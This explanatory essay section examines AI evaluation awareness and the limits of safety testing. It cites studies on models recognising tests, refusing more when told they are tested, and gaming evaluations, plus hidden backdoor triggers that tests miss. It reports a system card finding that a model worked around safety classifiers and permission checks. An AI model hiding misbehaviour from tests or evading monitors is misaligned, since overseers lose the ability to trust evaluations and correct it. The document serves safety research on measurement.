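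## Tests the model recognises and triggers the test never meets

Even if a developer draws test prompts at random from the right population, the model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. It might then behave more carefully than it does with real users, which would make the harmful-output rate in the evaluation grid too low.

### How often GPT-5.2 recognised tests

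Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 on real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations and conventional tests. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as ordinary use or a test. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developer intends. Another searched for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

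| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

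The copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of its mistakes on real conversations involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The copy got its near-perfect scores after seeing the whole transcript and being asked a direct question, so the scores do not show that GPT-5.2 noticed the tests while working on them. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in its own reasoning much less often, and the rate varied widely between tests. Almost all of the 26.8 percent comes from a single test about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the rate was 44 percent. In eight of the other 14 scheming tests, the rate was zero. These rates probably understate how often GPT-5.2 recognised a test, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it, as Anthropic reported Claude Mythos 5 sometimes did.

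A model may also recognise a test and behave no differently. A monitor rated how much GPT-5.2's stated awareness of being tested influenced its decisions, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.14 in the scheming tests and 0.05 in the reward-hacking tests. These ratings are one model's assessment of another's reasoning and don't show what GPT-5.2 would have done if it had not recognised the test.

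Larger models seem to be better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* measured this ability from the internal activity of 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that it rose steadily with size. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

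### An input that never varies within the grid

In the Aldous–Hoover formula, the fact that every conversation is part of a test belongs to the shared factor α. We can write it as a separate input t, which is 1 in a test and 0 in ordinary use, and let α′ stand for the rest of α:

$$X_{ij}=g(t,\alpha',\beta_i,\eta_j,\lambda_{ij}).$$

The evaluation grid estimates the average of g when t is 1, but the developer wants the average when t is 0.

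Suppose model A produces harmful output in 3 percent of conversations, both in tests and in real use. Model B behaves exactly like A in tests but produces harmful output in 9 percent of real conversations. Any given evaluation grid is equally probable under both models. Reordering the rows, comparing two halves of the prompts, resampling users and estimating variance components all use only the grid, so none of them can distinguish A from B. A larger grid only gives a narrower interval around 3 percent, which is the wrong rate for B in real use. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* similarly argues that passing a test shows that a model belongs to a class of policies that look alike under that test, some of which may behave differently in deployment.

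The rows and columns of the test grid can still be exchangeable when t is 1, and those of a grid of real conversations could be exchangeable when t is 0. The inference from the first grid to the second fails because they are not parts of the same grid.

In practice, a model may recognise some test prompts and not others, but comparing the two groups can mix the effect of t with other differences between the prompts. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sampled 500 responses from Qwen3-32B, an open model, to each of 55 harmful requests. The model refused 80 percent of the time when it described the request as a safety test in its reasoning, but only 35 percent when it mentioned no test. Part of this gap probably comes from the requests themselves, since those that look most like safety tests may also be the most blatantly harmful. Giving each request equal weight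 narrows the gap from 45 to 35 percentage points. To isolate the effect of recognising a test, a researcher has to change only the signs of a test.

### Experiments that change the signs of a test

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, did this with four open models in English and five Indian languages. They gave each model the same 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests several times, changing only a short note at the start. The table shows how much more often the models refused than when there was no note:

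| Content of the note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the product | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| Responses are logged and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| The conversation is a scored safety test | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |

Monitoring alone had little effect, and the models became only slightly more cautious with harmless requests. Refusals of harmful requests rose in every combination of model and language. If a model gave harmful answers to 10 percent of such requests when told it was being tested, an effect of this size would imply a rate of about 24 percent without being told. The models were fairly small, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in the two that offered it, so the figure may not apply to the leading models.

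The effect of recognising a test can change greatly from one model to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in an artificial environment that tempted them to cheat, and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. An analyst who used the effect measured on Fable 5.1 to correct Fable 5.2's test results would have corrected far too little. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one environment.

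Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an AI agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

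Zhuang and Aranguri found something similar when they edited Qwen3-32B's reasoning. They took responses that had not mentioned a test, replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a statement about what the user was testing, and let the model continue. The model refused about 22 percentage points less often when the statement was about its ability to follow complex instructions than when it was about its ability to refuse. Ten of the 11 statements they tried had an effect in the expected direction. One paragraph of the paper reverses the direction, apparently by mistake, since the paper's discussion and paired comparisons both match the direction given here.

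The input t therefore needs more values than yes and no, because behaviour also depends on what the model takes the test to be for. A developer can't assume that the rate measured in a test is either a lower or an upper limit on the rate in use.

In all these experiments, the researchers told the model about the test or wrote it into the model's reasoning. A model that infers from context that it is being tested may react differently. The versions without a cue may also have looked like tests, in which case the comparison would understate the effect.

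Anthropic has tried to avoid this problem with *steering*, which means changing a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers find a pattern of activity associated with tests, suppress it, and see whether behaviour changes. Suppressing the pattern sometimes increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned responses, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. In Claude Opus 4.6, it modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever sets up the model, according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Other kinds of misbehaviour changed little.

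Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the Opus result. The model may help with misuse more readily in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, and it would do the same with real requests. In that case, steering removes a safeguard that would still work after release, so the unsteered test result is the better forecast. Mowshowitz says it should not be very difficult to find out which explanation is right.

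More recent figures leave the size of the effect unclear. Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts from its automated audit, with access to the model's internal activity. The investigator connected awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model in 43 percent of the transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

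### A lower bound when triggers are rare in the test

A test can also fail because it hardly ever includes the circumstances that cause harm. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates the error this can cause for an evaluator who sees only a model's inputs and outputs. The result concerns a model with a hidden *trigger*, some property of the input that changes its behaviour. It uses four quantities:

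- ε is the highest probability that a test input contains the trigger.
- δ is the lowest probability that an input in deployment contains it, and is larger than ε.
- L is the difference in expected harm between inputs with and without the trigger, where harm runs from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of inputs the evaluator draws independently from the test distribution.

The trigger can be unrelated to whether the model recognises tests. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, but whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

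The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one. They behave identically unless the trigger is present, and in deployment the unsafe model causes at least δL more harm on average. The probability that a test contains no triggers is at least (1 − ε)^m, and then the evaluator gets the same results from both models. Srivastava proves that, however the evaluator turns test results into an estimate, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

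$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose the trigger appears in one in 100,000 test inputs and one in ten deployment inputs. Suppose also that it always causes harm in the unsafe model and never in the safe one. Then ε is 0.00001, δ is 0.1 and L is 1. A test of 10,000 inputs has a 90.5 percent chance of containing no triggers, and the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 2.3 percentage points.

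A simpler argument gives a bound twice as large as Srivastava's. If the safe model never causes harm, the correct answers are 0 percent for that model and 10 percent for the unsafe one. After a test with no triggers, the evaluator must give the same estimate for both models, so the two errors add up to at least 10 points and average at least 5. Tests contain no triggers 90.5 percent of the time, so the expected error for at least one model is at least 4.5 points. Srivastava's bound is smaller because the proof counts an error only when the estimate is closer to the wrong answer than to the right one.

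To have a 95 percent chance of including the trigger at least once, the evaluator would need about 300,000 test inputs.

These results show that a clean test cannot rule out the unsafe model. They do not show that such models are common, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. If a developer put the chance of having the unsafe model at one in 1,000, estimating zero harm after a clean test would give an expected error of at most 0.01 percentage points. But the developer would need evidence for the one in 1,000 figure, and a clean test provides hardly any.

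The GPT-5.2 measurements give some idea of how well a real model could hide misbehaviour from tests. Suppose a model misbehaved whenever it classified a conversation as real, and classified conversations as accurately as the separate copy did. It could then misbehave in about 95 percent of real conversations but in only about one of 10,000 scheming tests. Another 10,000 such tests would have roughly a 63 percent chance of including at least one in which it misbehaved. On the capability test that the copy recognised least reliably, the copy misclassified about 1 percent of transcripts as real use, so the model would misbehave in about 100 of 10,000 such tests. A model that misbehaved only when it classified a conversation as real with near certainty would be much harder to catch.

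Srivastava also considers evaluators who choose each input after seeing the earlier replies. The bound is then (εL/4)(1 − mε), or only about 0.0002 percentage points in the example. It is this small because the proof spreads the trigger at random over all possible inputs, which makes it equally rare in tests and in deployment. Srivastava needs cryptography to get a trigger that is common in deployment but that even an adaptive evaluator cannot find. Someone with a secret key has to put the trigger into deployment inputs, and nobody without the key can feasibly construct it. This could describe a deliberately planted backdoor, but it does not naturally describe a habit that a model picked up in ordinary training.

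### Realistic prompts

The most direct remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. *Rephrasing reduces eval awareness* describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could generally no longer recognise mathematics questions as tests after the author rewrote them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied open models in scenarios with AI agents. The plausibility of the task affected the models' awareness of being tested more than the realism of the setting did. Removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated this awareness, even in capable models.

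Anthropic relied partly on internal trial use and on isolated test environments that it believed Claude Opus 4.8 could not distinguish from real use. The results looked good, but the review *Claude Opus 4.8* doubts that these methods solve the problem.

If the model cannot tell the test from deployment, t has the same effect in both. This removes one obstacle to exchangeability, but the developer still has to choose the right prompts. Replaying recent conversations deals with both problems to some extent. The prompts come from real users, and GPT-5.2's copy classified replays as tests almost as often as it did real conversations. This is good evidence that replays do not look like conventional tests, but the model could still pick up on some other difference, such as a tool that responds oddly.

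### Random checks on live traffic

If the model is already in use, a developer can restore exchangeability by letting it reply as usual and only then choosing conversations to check, giving each the same chance of selection. The choice cannot affect replies that already exist, and all the conversations have t = 0, so the checked ones are exchangeable with the unchecked ones however good the model is at recognising tests.

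Suppose the developer checks 10,000 of a million conversations and finds three harmful ones. The estimated rate is 0.03 percent, or 300 harmful conversations in the full million, with a 95 percent interval of about 60 to 880. Even a model that knew about the checks could not limit its good behaviour to the conversations the developer would check.

Random checks also remove the gap between ε and δ on which Srivastava's bound depends. If a tenth of deployment inputs contain a trigger, about 1,000 of the 10,000 checked conversations will contain it. When ε and δ are equal, the bound for 10,000 inputs is at most about 0.001 percentage points. Ordinary sampling error remains, as in the interval above.

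A serious drawback of this remedy is that real users meet the model before the developer knows the rate. The developer can limit the harm by first releasing the model to a random 1 percent of users, who are exchangeable with the other 99 percent over the same period. Before any release, the developer could send copies of randomly chosen live messages to the new model and discard its replies. These prompts would be exchangeable with the rest of that day's traffic, but the model might still detect that it was not in the live product.

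Random checks measure average rates and are a poor defence against a single disaster. If the developer checks 1 percent of conversations, one catastrophic conversation has a 99 percent chance of going unchecked. As with any graded test, the estimated rate also leaves out harm that the reviewer fails to recognise.

### Monitoring every conversation

If a monitoring system examines every conversation, we can estimate the failure rate in those conversations without assuming exchangeability, but a forecast for next month still depends on that assumption.

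Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases in which it started other agents with permission checks turned off. Together these made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored replies. This evidence comes from real work, but only by Anthropic's employees, and the figure leaves out anything the monitor missed. Anthropic also found that the model was among its most capable at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

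### Evidence from inside the model

Research on a model's internal activity relies on an assumption about how the model works instead of on exchangeability. If researchers could find the mechanism that represents "this is a test" and show that it does not affect harmful behaviour, the developer would have a reason to apply test results to deployment even though the model can tell the two apart.

Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it is responding to signs of a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use Python type hints more often in contexts that looked like tests. They then resampled parts of one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like contexts. For a smaller model, the gap after the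 same treatment was 65 points. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before a sentence about being in a test, the model produced the same kind of statement again in 66 percent of continuations.

Steering changes a model's internal patterns to suppress evaluation awareness, but it is hard to know what else it changes. Zhuang and Aranguri cite findings that the patterns researchers use for this overlap with those for a user's intentions, and that unrelated patterns can work just as well. A change in behaviour after steering may therefore have little to do with whether the model recognises a test.

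A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Srivastava shows how it could estimate the share p of deployment inputs that activate a hidden trigger. If the probe flags a share q of them, then

$$p=\frac{q-(1-a)}{a+b-1},$$

where a is the share of ordinary inputs that the probe correctly leaves alone and b is the share of trigger inputs that it catches. With a = 0.99 and b = 0.9, a probe that flags 9.9 percent of inputs implies that 10 percent contain the trigger. For a rare trigger the estimate becomes fragile. If the trigger appears in one input in 10,000, the probe flags about 1.009 percent of inputs, almost all of them by mistake, and a tiny error in a would swamp the result.

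The probe therefore still needs inputs from deployment, and the developer needs examples of the trigger to measure b. Srivastava also states how many samples are enough to estimate the total risk with a probe, but this guarantee does not hold as stated because its proof uses test data to estimate the harm triggers cause. If the test data contain almost no triggers, a probe cannot reveal how much harm they do.
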